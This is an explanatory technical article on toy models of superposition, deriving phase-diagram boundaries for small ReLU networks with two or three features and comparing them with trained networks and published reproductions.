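# Predicted phase diagrams of toy superposition networks, compared with what training reaches

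## What is the network, and what does a phase diagram of it show?

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network whose only task is to copy its input through a middle layer that holds fewer numbers, or dimensions, than the input. Each number in the input stands for one feature. The middle layer has too few dimensions to give each feature its own, so the network must either drop some features or have several share dimensions, where they can interfere with each other. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

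Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave the model its standard form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They proposed superposition to explain why single neurons in larger networks often respond to several unrelated things. In a toy network, the experimenter makes up the features and so knows exactly what they are, which is seldom true of a language model. For the smallest versions, one can also work out on paper which arrangement of features gives the lowest error, draw the answer as a map, and then train networks to see whether they reach the predicted arrangement.

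### The data, the network and the loss

The input is a list of n numbers, called features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The features vary independently. The density p = 1 − S, the probability that a feature is non-zero, is often easier to think about. At p = 1 every feature is non-zero in every input, and at p = 0.01 a given feature is non-zero in about one input in a hundred.

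The network first multiplies the input x by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. This gives the hidden vector h = Wx, which has only m numbers. To get back to n numbers the network multiplies h by the same matrix turned on its side (the transpose, Wᵀ), adds a constant b to each output (the bias), and replaces every negative result with zero. That last operation is the ReLU, and the whole network is

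x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction of feature i in the hidden space. When feature i has the value x_i, it adds x_i W_i to h. Because the second step reuses W, output i measures how far h points along W_i. Elhage and colleagues used W in both steps partly because this makes clear which direction belongs to which feature. The n columns and n biases therefore describe the network completely.

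Training tries to make the loss small. The loss is the squared error of each output, multiplied by that feature's importance I_i, summed over features and averaged over inputs:

L = average of Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)².

An error on a feature with importance 10 adds ten times as much to the loss as the same error on a feature with importance 1. Multiplying all the importances by the same number rescales the loss without moving its minimum, so only their ratios matter.

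### Why overlap costs little when features are rare

When two arrows are not at right angles, a non-zero value of one feature leaks into the output of the other. Elhage and colleagues call this leakage interference and weigh it against the benefit of representing an extra feature. In a linear network, which is the same network without the ReLU, the harm from interference is always at least as large as that benefit. The best linear network represents the m most important features with arrows at right angles and drops the rest.

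The ReLU changes this because it sets negative leakage to zero. Take two features and one hidden dimension, with W = [1, −1] and both biases at zero. The hidden layer is a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Suppose x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0. Then h = 0.8, so the first output is 0.8, and the second is 0 because the ReLU removes the −0.8. Both outputs are correct. If x₂ is 0.5 instead, the two features partly cancel, h = 0.3, and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, each wrong by 0.5. Each output is always wrong by the smaller of the two feature values, so this network makes errors only when both features are present.

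How often that happens depends on the density. Both features are non-zero with probability p², and exactly one is with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 1, both are non-zero on every input. At p = 0.01, both are non-zero on one input in 10,000, while about one input in 50 contains a single feature, which the network copies perfectly. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature appears, so the average error from dropping shrinks roughly in proportion to p. The average error from sharing shrinks with p², so as p falls, sharing must eventually give the lower error.

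The same reasoning applies to larger networks. Elhage and colleagues split the loss into terms by how many features are non-zero at once. When inputs are very sparse, the terms for zero or one non-zero feature dominate. In those terms, negative interference adds no loss because the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative bias helps further by pushing small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it too.

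*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, quantifies what the ReLU contributes when two features are stored in one dimension. Any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but with a ReLU the unexplained share goes to zero as the features become rarer.

### Three outcomes for a feature

With one hidden dimension, the hidden space is a line, and each feature's arrow points left or right from zero. We call the second feature the extra feature because its importance is the one the experimenter varies.

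If W = [1, 0], the extra feature's arrow has no length and the feature is ignored. Its output cannot respond to the input, so the network does best by setting the bias to the feature's average value, p/2. If W = [0, 1], the extra feature is dedicated, meaning it has the line to itself, and the ordinary feature is dropped. If W = [1, −1], the extra feature is shared. The two arrows have equal length and point in opposite directions, so the features form an antipodal pair.

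Flipping both signs, to [−1, 1], gives the same outputs. More generally, rotating or mirroring all the arrows together doesn't change what the network computes, so only their lengths and the angles between them matter. With two hidden dimensions, the arrows lie in a plane. Three features might then form one dedicated feature and an antipodal pair at right angles to it, with the whole arrangement at any tilt. Features can also spread around the plane as the corners of a polygon, called a k-gon if there are k of them. All k features are then in superposition, though no two need be exact opposites.

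### The map and its two versions

A phase diagram in physics shows whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at each combination of temperature and pressure. Elhage and colleagues borrowed the idea. One axis of their diagram is the density of all the features, from 1 down to 0.01. The other is the relative importance of the extra feature, from 0.1 to 10, with the ordinary features fixed at 1. The colour at each point tells what happens to the extra feature there. (Their text labels the density axis "sparsity", but a sparsity of 1.0 would make every input zero, so the values must be densities.)

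The phase diagram for two features in one dimension is symmetric. Giving the extra feature an importance of 10, when the ordinary feature has an importance of 1, creates the same problem as giving it an importance of 0.1, with the two features swapped. So wherever the extra feature gets the dimension to itself at importance I, it should be ignored at 1/I.

The derived diagram requires no training. One calculates the loss of a few candidate solutions, here [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], at every point and colours the point by the candidate with the lowest loss. Each boundary is a line along which two candidates have equal loss. The diagram cannot show a solution missing from the list of candidates, even if that solution has a lower loss.

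To make an observed diagram, the experimenter picks a grid of densities and importances, trains networks at each combination (a cell), and measures what happened to the extra feature. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks per cell, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. If half the networks in a cell ignore the extra feature and half store it in superposition, averaging gives the cell an intermediate colour that matches none of them.

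Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, give all features equal importance and use different axes, the number of hidden dimensions and the average number of non-zero features per input. Colour shows the fraction of features that the network represents, and the boundary marks a critical width, the number of hidden dimensions above which the network stores every feature.

### Why training can miss the best solution

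A run is one training of the network from small random numbers, called the starting weights. Gradient descent improves these weights step by step. At each step the program feeds in a batch of random inputs, calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little that way. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, so that someone else can repeat the run.

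Gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves, even when a very different set would have a lower loss. Suppose a run for two features in one dimension starts at W = [0.3, 0.2]. One weight has to change sign to reach the antipodal pair, and as it passes through zero, the network doesn't store that feature at all. The run gets there only if the loss keeps falling along the way, or if the randomness of the batches carries it over a small rise. If the starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, half of all runs begin with both weights having the same sign. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent has trouble moving between different geometries of five features in a plane, so they had to fit each model several times and keep the result with the lowest loss.

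A training run can also stop too early. Training pushes a network to store a feature only on inputs where that feature is nonzero, so the network learns rare features slowly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of methods for finding features inside networks, points out that a step count chosen for dense features can leave networks with sparse features under-trained. Such a network would reach the predicted result with more steps, unlike one that is stuck.

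The remaining possibility is that the calculation is wrong because the true optimum was missing from its list of candidates. Comparing losses helps to distinguish these cases. If the trained network has a higher loss than the best candidate, it did not reach the optimum, either because it got stuck or because training ended too soon. If its loss is clearly lower, it found a solution that the derivation left out.

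### Placing a trained network on the map

Trained weights are seldom exactly 0 or 1, so sorting networks into the three outcomes requires a measurement. The simplest measure is the norm |W_i|, the length of a feature's arrow. It is close to 1 for a feature that the network represents, whether dedicated or shared, and close to 0 for one that it ignores.

To measure how much feature i overlaps with the others, Elhage and colleagues project every other feature's arrow W_j onto Ŵ_i, which is W_i scaled to length 1, and add up the squares of the results. This gives Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i·W_j)². The sum is 0 when all the other arrows are at right angles to feature i's. A value of 1 or more means that some group of other features can drive output i as strongly as feature i does.

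Feature dimensionality combines the two:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)².

The sum here runs over all features, including i. For the dedicated extra feature in W = [0, 1], the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 0 + 1, so D = 1. In the antipodal pair [1, −1], the numerator is still 1, but both features contribute 1 to the denominator, so D = 1/2 for each. For the ignored feature in [1, 0], the formula is undefined because an arrow of length zero has no direction. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call the same quantity capacity in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* and set it to 0 in this case. That value fits the nearby case W = [1, 0.1], where the second feature has D = 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. In a regular k-gon, each feature has D = 2/k, or 2/5 for a pentagon.

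We can therefore read D_i as the share of a dimension that feature i holds, and the shares cannot add up to more than m, the number of hidden dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues prove this bound. For each feature i, let v_i be the vector of its dot products with all n features, scaled to length 1. The square of entry i of v_i is D_i. All the v_i lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions, because they are scaled rows of WᵀW, whose rank is at most m. Entry i of a unit vector in that subspace can be no larger than the length of the projection onto the subspace of the unit vector along coordinate axis i. The squared lengths of all n projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the D_i add up to at most m. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses the bound as a test for superposition. If the D_i add up to m while the network represents more than m features, some of those features must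 be sharing dimensions.

D doesn't change when all the arrows shrink together, so W = [0.1, 0] gives the first feature D = 1 even though the network returns only a hundredth of its value. The norm therefore has to be checked as well. D also loses the sign of the overlaps, because it squares them. The weights [1, 1] and [1, −1] both give D = 1/2 for each feature, but with [1, 1] and zero biases, both outputs equal x₁ + x₂, so the features can't be told apart. Only a negative dot product between the two arrows identifies an antipodal pair.

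## How are the phase boundaries derived?

Elhage and colleagues had no general formula for the best weights of a ReLU network, and they list finding one among their open questions. But the loss of a candidate with fixed weights and biases is an ordinary integral. Their article gives the weights of each candidate but not its biases, and the integrals are in a separate notebook. We therefore calculate the losses from the definitions of the data and the network. The choice of biases moves the boundaries considerably.

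### What each candidate costs

Call the ordinary feature x₁, with importance 1, and the extra feature x₂, with importance I. A random value spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, and its square averages 1/3. With density p, each feature therefore averages p/2 and its square averages p/3. The variance of a feature, its average squared distance from its own average, is

V = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

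With W = [1, 0], the hidden number is h = x₁, so output 1 returns x₁ exactly if its bias is zero. Output 2 receives nothing from the hidden layer, so it is a constant c. Its average squared error is p/3 − cp + c², which has its minimum value, V, at c = p/2. Omitting the extra feature therefore gives a loss of I·V. With W = [0, 1], the network omits the ordinary feature instead, and the loss is V.

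Guo and colleagues take the same step for a network that stores m of its n features without overlap. The stored features have zero bias and add no loss. The output for each ignored feature is the positive part of its bias, whose value is chosen to minimise the loss. On the data used here, with all importances equal to 1, the total loss would be (n − m)V.

For the antipodal pair W = [1, −1] with zero biases, we need the average square of the smaller feature value, since that is the error of each output. When both features are non-zero, their smaller value exceeds t with probability (1 − t)². Its density is therefore 2(1 − t), and its average square is

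∫₀¹ 2t²(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

Both features are non-zero with probability p², so each output contributes p²/6 before weighting by importance. The pair costs (1 + I)p²/6.

Suppose the extra feature is half as important as the ordinary one, so I = 0.5. At density p = 0.3, the loss is 0.039 if the model ignores the extra feature, 0.078 if it ignores the ordinary feature, and 0.023 if it stores both as a pair. At p = 0.6, the corresponding losses are 0.055, 0.110 and 0.090. Storing the pair gives the lowest loss at the first density and ignoring the extra feature gives the lowest at the second, so a boundary must lie between them.

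### Where the losses are equal

When I is below 1, dropping the extra feature always costs less than dropping the ordinary one. That leaves two candidates to compare:

I(p/3 − p²/4) = (1 + I)p²/6.

Dividing by p and multiplying by 12 gives I(4 − 3p) = 2(1 + I)p, and so

p = 4I/(2 + 5I).

The pair has the lower loss below this density. When I is above 1, dropping the ordinary feature is the cheaper alternative, and setting V equal to (1 + I)p²/6 gives

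p = 4/(5 + 2I).

Replacing I by 1/I turns one formula into the other, as the diagram's symmetry requires.

The boundary is at p = 0.444 for I = 0.5 and rises to p = 4/7, or about 0.571, at I = 1, where all three candidates have the same loss. Above p = 4/7, a vertical line at I = 1 separates the region where the extra feature is ignored from the region where it has the dimension to itself. The boundary falls to p = 0.16 at I = 0.1 and I = 10, the two ends of the importance axis in Elhage and colleagues' diagram. Below that density, the pair is the best of the three candidates at every importance shown.

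For an unimportant extra feature, the boundary is close to p = 2I. Sharing increases the loss by about p²/6, almost all of it from the ordinary feature, while storing the extra feature reduces the loss by about Ip/3. A feature with importance 0.01 would therefore have to appear in fewer than about 2% of inputs for sharing to lower the total loss.

The list has only three fixed settings, so the best one can't change gradually. At the boundary where the extra feature goes from ignored to shared, its arrow jumps from length 0 to length 1. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, because the two loss curves cross there and the slope of the lowest loss changes abruptly.

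### The same diagram without a bias

If the network has no bias, the output for an ignored feature is stuck at zero. Its average squared error is then p/3 instead of V. The antipodal pair above already had zero biases, so its loss stays the same. Equating the new losses gives

p = 2I/(1 + I) for I up to 1, and p = 2/(1 + I) above it.

The corner at I = 1 moves from p = 4/7 to p = 1. Two equally important features should now share the dimension at any density below 1, even at p = 0.9, where both are present in 81% of inputs.

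The bias matters less as features become rarer. Setting it to the feature's average reduces the loss from ignoring that feature by a fraction 3p/4, which is 43% at p = 4/7 but 12% at p = 0.16. At I = 0.1, removing the bias therefore moves the boundary only from 0.160 to 0.182.

The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* analyses a network of this kind, with no bias anywhere. It compares the same three candidates and also W = [0, 0], which stores nothing and becomes useful only with a penalty on large weights. The post evaluates the integrals with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With the penalty set to zero, the integrals give the no-bias losses above. Two correct derivations of the phase diagram for two features in one dimension can therefore put the corner in different places, depending on whether the network has a bias.

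The no-bias diagram also omits a candidate. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' article, Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, calculated the exact loss for every choice of the two weights, again without biases. He treated the zeros in the data as spikes in the distribution and integrated only over inputs where the ReLU's argument is positive. He found that when features are dense and both matter, the loss has a minimum where both weights are close to 1/√2 and have the same sign. He calls this the "confused feature" regime because the network stores the sum of the two features and can't separate them.

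With W = [1/√2, 1/√2], both outputs equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each is off by half the difference between the features. The squared difference of two independent features averages 2V, so the total loss is (1 + I)V/2. This is lower than the loss of the pair W = [1, −1] whenever p exceeds 4/7, at any importance. At I = 1 and p = 1, it is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for each of the three listed candidates without a bias. The no-bias boundary is therefore wrong around its corner, because the list of candidates omits this better solution.

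Restoring the bias removes this advantage. Ignoring the less important feature then gives a loss of V times the smaller of I and 1, while the confused solution gives a loss of V times the average of I and 1. The two losses are equal at I = 1, and ignoring the feature gives the lower loss at every other value of I.

### What the antipodal pair gains from a bias

The comparison so far uses the best possible bias for the ignored feature but zero biases for the antipodal pair. This is unfair to the pair, because W = [1, −1] with zero biases is not a minimum of the training loss.

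When both features are present and x₁ is larger, output 1 is x₁ − x₂, which is too low by x₂. It is never too high. Raising its bias b₁ slightly should therefore help. The slope of the loss in b₁ is twice the average of output minus target, counting only inputs where the ReLU's argument is positive. Both features are present with probability p², x₁ is the larger in half of those cases, and the smaller value averages 1/3. The slope at b₁ = 0 is

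2 × p² × 1/2 × (−1/3) = −p²/3.

For the extra feature's bias, the slope is −Ip²/3. A positive bias does add an error when neither feature is present, but that error grows as b², so at first it costs almost nothing. Gradient descent started exactly at the pair would move away from it by raising both biases. (An antipodal pair has no positive interference for a negative bias to remove.)

We can also calculate how far the biases should rise. With the weights fixed at [1, −1] and a bias b between 0 and 1, each output's average squared error is

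F(b) = (1 − p)b² + pb³/3 + p²[(1 − b)³/3 − (1 − b)⁴/6].

The (1 − p)b² term comes from inputs where the other feature is zero, so the bias is pure error. The pb³/3 term comes from inputs where the other feature is nonzero but smaller than b, and the remaining terms come from inputs where both features are present and the other one is larger than b. At p = 4/7, the best bias is about 0.114, which cuts the error by 12%, from 0.0544 to 0.0480. At p = 0.1, the best bias is only about 0.002 and makes practically no difference.

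The last column below lists the densities, found numerically, at which this improved pair has the same loss as ignoring a feature. At densities below each value, the pair has the lower loss.

| Relative importance I | Best bias for the ignored feature only | No biases | Best biases for all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 10 | 0.160 | 0.182 | 0.161 |
| 0.2 or 5 | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 or 2 | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.465 |
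| 1 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 0.627 |

The three versions of the boundary nearly agree when features are rare and diverge as density rises. If every network trained at I = 1 and p = 0.6 ended up as an antipodal pair, that would contradict the first version, which puts the boundary at p = 0.571, but agree with the last, which puts it at p = 0.627. The mismatch with the first version would come from the candidate's biases, not from training.

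Even 0.627 depends on keeping the arrows at length 1. Suppose they shrink to W = [1/√2, −1/√2] and both biases are p/2. Before the ReLU, each output's error is the difference between (x₁ + x₂)/2 and its mean, and the total loss is again (1 + I)V/2. The ReLU then replaces every negative output with zero, which brings it closer to the target because features are never negative. At I = 1, the shortened pair therefore has a lower loss at every density below 1 than ignoring a feature does.

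The gain is small, about 3% at p = 0.63 and 0.3% at p = 0.8, and it occurs only in a very thin region. At p = 0.8, these particular weights beat ignoring a feature only for importances between about 0.993 and 1.007, which a grid running from 0.1 to 10 would almost certainly miss. At the dense end of the diagram near I = 1, ignoring either feature, confusing the two, and storing a shortened pair all give nearly the same loss, so the choice among them in a derivation rests on a small margin.

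### Three features in two dimensions

Now suppose the network has two hidden dimensions and three features. Two are ordinary features with importance 1, and the third is the extra one. Elhage and colleagues label each candidate by an input direction that W maps to h = 0. For example, W ⊥ [0, 1, 1] means that the second and third features cancel when they have equal values, so their arrows point in opposite directions. The first feature then has a dimension of its own.

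A dedicated feature adds no loss, because its arrow is at right angles to the others. The formulas for two features therefore carry over, with the best bias for an ignored feature and zero biases for a pair:

| Candidate | Extra feature | Ordinary features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| W ⊥ [0, 0, 1] | ignored | both dedicated | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| W ⊥ [1, 0, 0] | dedicated | one ignored, one dedicated | p/3 − p²/4 |
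| W ⊥ [0, 1, 1] | shared | one shared, one dedicated | (1 + I)p²/6 |
| W ⊥ [1, 1, 0] | dedicated | both shared | p²/3 |

When I is below 1, errors on the extra feature count for less, so dropping it adds less loss than dropping any other feature, and putting it in a pair adds less loss than pairing two others. The best solution is therefore one of these two options, and the boundary between them is the same as before, p = 4I/(2 + 5I).

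For I above 1, both remaining candidates give the extra feature its own dimension and differ only in how they treat the two ordinary features. Equating p/3 − p²/4 with p²/3 gives p = 4/7, whatever the value of I. Below that density the ordinary features share a dimension, and above it the network drops one of them. The diagram's colours show only what happens to the extra feature, so the boundary at p = 4/7 doesn't appear and the whole half with I above 1 has a single colour.

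This differs from the two-feature diagram, where a rare extra feature shares its dimension unless its importance exceeds a limit. Take I = 5 and p = 0.1. With two features and one dimension, the best candidate is the antipodal pair, which has a loss of 0.010, compared with 0.031 for dropping the ordinary feature. With three features and two dimensions, pairing the extra feature with an ordinary one still gives a loss of 0.010, but pairing the two ordinary features gives only 0.0033, so the extra feature gets a dedicated dimension.

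All four regions meet at I = 1 and p = 4/7. Crossing I = 1 changes the extra feature from shared to dedicated if p is below 4/7, and from ignored to dedicated if p is above 4/7.

As before, the boundary depends on the bias. The line at p = 4/7 moves to p = 1 without any biases and to p = 0.627 with the best biases for the pair. If the pair's arrows can also shrink, pairing the two ordinary features is at least as good as dropping one at every density below 1. This holds for every I above 1 because the two ordinary features are always equally important.

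### The triangle that the derivation leaves out

Elhage and colleagues mention a fifth candidate that they did not consider, W ⊥ [1, 1, 1], which puts all three features in superposition together. Its three arrows point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Later in the article, they say that a triangle is the optimal strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features. If that were always true, their derived diagram would be missing the best solution along the whole line I = 1.

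Suppose I = 1, each arrow has length 1 and the biases are zero. The triangle's arrows are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only one feature is present, with value x, its own output is x and the other two receive −x/2, which the ReLU sets to zero. The triangle therefore makes no error on such an input, and neither does an antipodal pair with the third feature in its own dimension.

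*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) obtains a closed formula for the loss by taking the limit of extreme sparsity, in which every input has exactly one non-zero feature. This common simplification doesn't help here because both arrangements have zero loss in that limit. Any difference between them must come from inputs with at least two non-zero features.

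Suppose two features are present, with values u and v. Their outputs are ReLU(u − v/2) and ReLU(v − u/2), while the absent feature's output is zero, as it should be. The first output misses by v/2 if u is larger than v/2, and otherwise by u. Its average squared error is

∫₀¹ (v²/4)(1 − v/2) dv + ∫₀^½ u²(1 − 2u) du = 5/96 + 1/96 = 1/16.

The other output has the same average error, so an input with two active features has an average loss of 1/8. Three features form three pairs, and when features are rare, each pair occurs with probability close to p². The triangle's expected loss is therefore about 3p²/8. This is 12.5% higher than the loss of the antipodal pair with a dedicated feature, which is p²/3.

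Inputs with all three features make the comparison worse for the triangle. Each output then misses by its own feature's value or by the average of the other two, whichever is smaller, and the square of that error averages 1/6. The exact loss of this triangle is

3p²(1 − p)/8 + p³/2 = 3p²/8 + p³/8,

which is above p²/3 at every density. For other importances, the loss is (2 + I)(p²/8 + p³/24), and the better of the two pairings always costs less.

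In a linear network, where interference grows with the square of the dot product, the triangle has less interference than the antipodal pair. The triangle has three dot products of −1/2, whose squares add up to 3/4, while the antipodal pair has one dot product of −1, whose square is 1. With a ReLU, the loss from interference between two rare features whose arrows have dot product −c is p²(2c²/3 − c³/3). The −c³/3 term appears because the output can't fall below zero, so the error can't exceed the feature's own value. This term halves the loss for the antipodal pair (c = 1) but reduces it by only a quarter for the triangle (c = 1/2).

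Adjusting the lengths and biases changes these losses only by terms of order p³ or smaller, so the ranking holds for sufficiently rare features. The triangle is barely a local minimum in this regime, because turning its arrows steadily towards a pair plus a dedicated feature raises the loss by only about one part in 5,000 before the loss starts to fall.

The answer is different for dense features. Elhage and colleagues argued for the triangle because [1, 1, 1] is the best direction for the network to give up. Giving up exactly that direction produces arrows of length √(2/3), and the best linear bias is p/2. This is a bad choice for rare features, because without the biases the network returns only two thirds of each feature, and with them it makes an error on every empty input. But when features are dense, the short triangle has the same advantage as the shortened pair. Its loss at I = 1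 is exactly V before the ReLU is applied, the same as ignoring one feature, and the ReLU then lowers it.

At p = 2/3, the integrals are simple enough to do by hand. The bias is 1/3, and output 1 is ReLU((2x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1)/3). The ReLU lowers the total loss by 1/162, from 1/9 to 17/162. The candidates compare as follows, at equal importance:

| Arrangement at p = 2/3, I = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Pair plus dedicated feature, zero biases | 0.148 |
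| One feature ignored, best bias | 0.111 |
| Pair plus dedicated feature, best length and biases | about 0.107 |
| Short triangle, biases of 1/3 | 0.105 |

So the remark about triangles is wrong for rare features but may well be right for common ones, and the derived three-feature diagram is missing a region. At p = 2/3, this short triangle, in which the extra feature shares with both of the others, has a lower loss than all four listed candidates for importances between about 0.92 and 1.18. The derived diagram instead shows the extra feature there as either ignored or dedicated, with the boundary at I = 1.

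## Do trained two- and three-feature networks land where the derivation says?

In both of Elhage and colleagues' diagrams, trained networks fall into the regions the derivation predicts, and the regions border each other as predicted. It is harder to say how closely the boundaries line up, because the published comparisons are visual.

### From trained weights to a colour

For each cell of the observed diagrams, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the other nine. Those networks had biases, so they should be compared with a derived boundary whose corner lies at p = 0.571 or 0.627, not with the no-bias boundary.

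Each cell's colour combines the extra feature's norm and its overlap with the other features. The overlap distinguishes dedicated from shared features only when the norm is near 1. With W = [1, 0.01], for example, the overlap is 1 even though the network barely represents the extra feature.

Discarding the worst of ten networks hides rare failures but not common ones. If each run has a 10% chance of ending at a worse solution, discarding the worst cuts the expected share of failed runs from 10% to about 4%. If the chance is 50%, the share falls only to 44%. A region can therefore look clean even if one run in ten fails there.

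### Region by region

When features are dense, trained networks with two features and one dimension ignore the extra feature if its relative importance I is below about 1, and give it the dimension if I is higher. As density falls, a region of superposition opens between these two outcomes and widens, as the derivation predicts. Elhage and colleagues report that the norm and overlap change abruptly in both the derived and the observed diagrams.

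The match is weakest around the corner where the three regions meet. McGrath, in his comment on the article, calls this part of the observed diagram "blurry" and suggests this is because the best weights there, according to his exact loss surfaces, often resemble one of the three candidates without equalling it and can change smoothly with density. His calculation leaves out biases, which the trained networks had, so it can't confirm this explanation alone. But the shortened pair, which does use biases, also nearly ties with the listed candidates in this area, so we'd expect some blending.

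With three features in two dimensions, the left half of the diagram has the same boundary between ignoring the extra feature and having it share a dimension. In the right half, where I is above 1, the trained networks give the extra feature its own dimension at all densities. This asymmetry tests the derivation better than the general shape of the two-feature diagram, where a rare extra feature of moderate importance shares a dimension on both sides of I = 1.

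The three-feature diagram leaves two predictions untested. One is the line at p = 4/7 on the right, which the colours can't show. The other is the short triangle missing from the list of candidates. At p = 2/3, it beats the listed candidates over only about 5% of the diagram's logarithmic importance axis, so a grid with 20 columns would have about one column there.

### What a match by eye can establish

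Elhage and colleagues do not report how often the derived and observed diagrams agree, or how far apart their boundaries are. They conclude only that the diagrams "suggest that there really is a phase change" between ways of storing features.

Comparing two diagrams by eye is enough to check which regions exist and which of them touch, and to rule out large errors. On a logarithmic density axis from 1 to 0.01, moving the corner from p = 0.571 to p = 1 shifts it by 12% of the diagram's height, which a reader would probably notice. Giving the antipodal pair its best biases moves the corner from 0.571 to 0.627, a shift of 2%. At I = 0.1, the three versions of the boundary differ by at most 3% of the height.

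The visual match supports the basic argument that the loss from sharing falls faster than the loss from ignoring a feature. But we can't use it to determine which version of the derivation is right, because the versions differ most at the corner, where the observed diagram is least clear.

The colours also don't show the sign of the overlap, so the confused solution and the shortened pair look identical. In their reply to McGrath, Elhage and colleagues say they hadn't realised that the same-sign weights could be a solution for uncorrelated features. They could not have learned this from the observed diagram.

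A quantitative comparison would classify each run's outcome using the sign and size of the overlap, then count how often that outcome has the lowest derived loss. One could also locate the boundary by finding, for each importance, the density at which half the runs change outcome. Both need only the weights that the experiment already produces.

### The dense case with equal importance

We can predict where some of the disagreement should lie. Take two features in one dimension at p = 1, and let A = |W₁|² and C = |W₂|², where the second feature is the extra one. If each bias has its best value, only the features' deviations from their means matter, and these are independent with variance V.

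With the ReLU inactive, the error of the first output is (1 − A) times the first departure, minus W₁W₂ times the second. Its average square is V[(1 − A)² + AC]. The second output gives the same expression with A and C exchanged, multiplied by I. Dividing the total loss by V gives

L/V = (1 − A)² + AC + I(1 − C)² + I·AC.

At I = 1 this simplifies to

L/V = 1 + (1 − A − C)².

The loss depends only on the sum A + C, and every pair of weights with A + C = 1 is equally good. These solutions form a circle that includes [1, 0], [0, 1], the confused solution and the shortened pair. Training therefore pushes the sum toward 1 but doesn't favor any particular split. Discarding the run with the highest loss doesn't help, because all the runs end with practically the same loss.

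If the biases always keep their best values, training changes the length of the weight vector but not the ratio of its two weights. If the random starting weights favour no direction, the extra feature's squared norm C then averages 1/2 across runs, and so does its overlap, which equals 1 − C here. A cell coloured from those averages would match none of the three outcomes.

Now let I differ from 1. On the circle A + C = 1, the loss becomes

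L/V = C + I·A = I + (1 − I)C.

The slope of the loss in C is 1 − I. When I is below 1, the slope pushes C towards 0, so the network should end up ignoring the extra feature. When I is above 1, it pushes C towards 1. This matches the derived diagram, but the push is proportional to |1 − I|, so it vanishes at the boundary, where I = 1.

Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, an error in the total length shrinks at a rate of about 8V, while the unwanted weight shrinks at about 2V|1 − I|. At I = 0.9, dropping the unwanted feature therefore takes about 40 times as long as correcting the length, and at I = 0.99 about 400 times as long. A network at I = 0.99 that still splits its length equally has a loss only 0.5% above the optimum. Other optimisers would change these ratios, but we should expect, along the dense part of the line I = 1, a band of networks that have not yet dropped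 either feature.

Even at p = 1, the ReLU clips a few outputs for unequal splits, which lowers the loss by at most about 0.08% before the biases readjust. This matters only within about 1% of I = 1. The effect grows as the density falls, and the tie then breaks in favour of superposition.

Three features in two dimensions give a similar result. Here the network must lose one direction n of the three-dimensional input, where n has length 1. Its loss is

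L/V = 1 + (I − 1)n₃²,

and at I = 1 every direction costs the same. For I below 1, the best choice is to lose the extra feature. For I above 1, the best choice is any direction that doesn't involve the extra feature, so the two ordinary features remain undecided however important the extra one is.

The triangle would be hard to identify from the colours. In the short triangle, the extra feature has norm 0.82 and overlap 1/3. Across networks that lose random directions, its norm averages 0.79 and its overlap 1/3. A cell averaged over nine triangles could therefore have nearly the same colour as one averaged over nine unrelated arrangements.

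Some direct evidence of this degeneracy comes from larger networks. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. They note that at p = 1 the networks store arbitrary directions instead of individual features. They believe this is why their plot of feature dimensionality lacks a cluster of dedicated features at D = 1.

### Independent reproductions

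At least two outside researchers, McGrath and Kshitij Sachan, reproduced the phase diagrams before the article appeared. Sachan was then a research intern at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Elhage and colleagues say that the replications in their comments section used new code, written from the description in an early draft. A programming error is therefore unlikely to have produced the observed regions. Other commenters reproduced different parts of the article. Neither McGrath nor Sachan gives a cell-by-cell count of agreement.

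Elhage and colleagues also released two public notebooks, one for the derived diagrams and one that reproduces some of their core figures. *Toy Models of Superposition - Code Companion* (2024), a blog post with its own public notebook, recreates every plot in the article. The post doesn't measure how well the observed and derived diagrams agree, but others could use its code as a starting point for doing so.

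*Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* describes the match more cautiously. It trains networks without biases, with and without a penalty on large weights, and calls the resulting diagram "quite noisy". The derived diagram "does not match the empirical one perfectly" but is "not too far off". The colours in the empirical diagram depend only on the sizes of the two weights, so the confused solution, which beats the listed candidates near the corner of the no-bias diagram, looks like superposition. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore be false.

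Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues compared the predicted optimum with training results for a different network, one whose optimum they could derive completely. The network must compute the sum of v_i x_i² over all features from the squares of a few hidden numbers, where v_i is the importance of feature i. One axis of the phase diagram is importance, and the other is the kurtosis k, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If a feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise spread evenly between −1 and 1, then k = 1.8/p.

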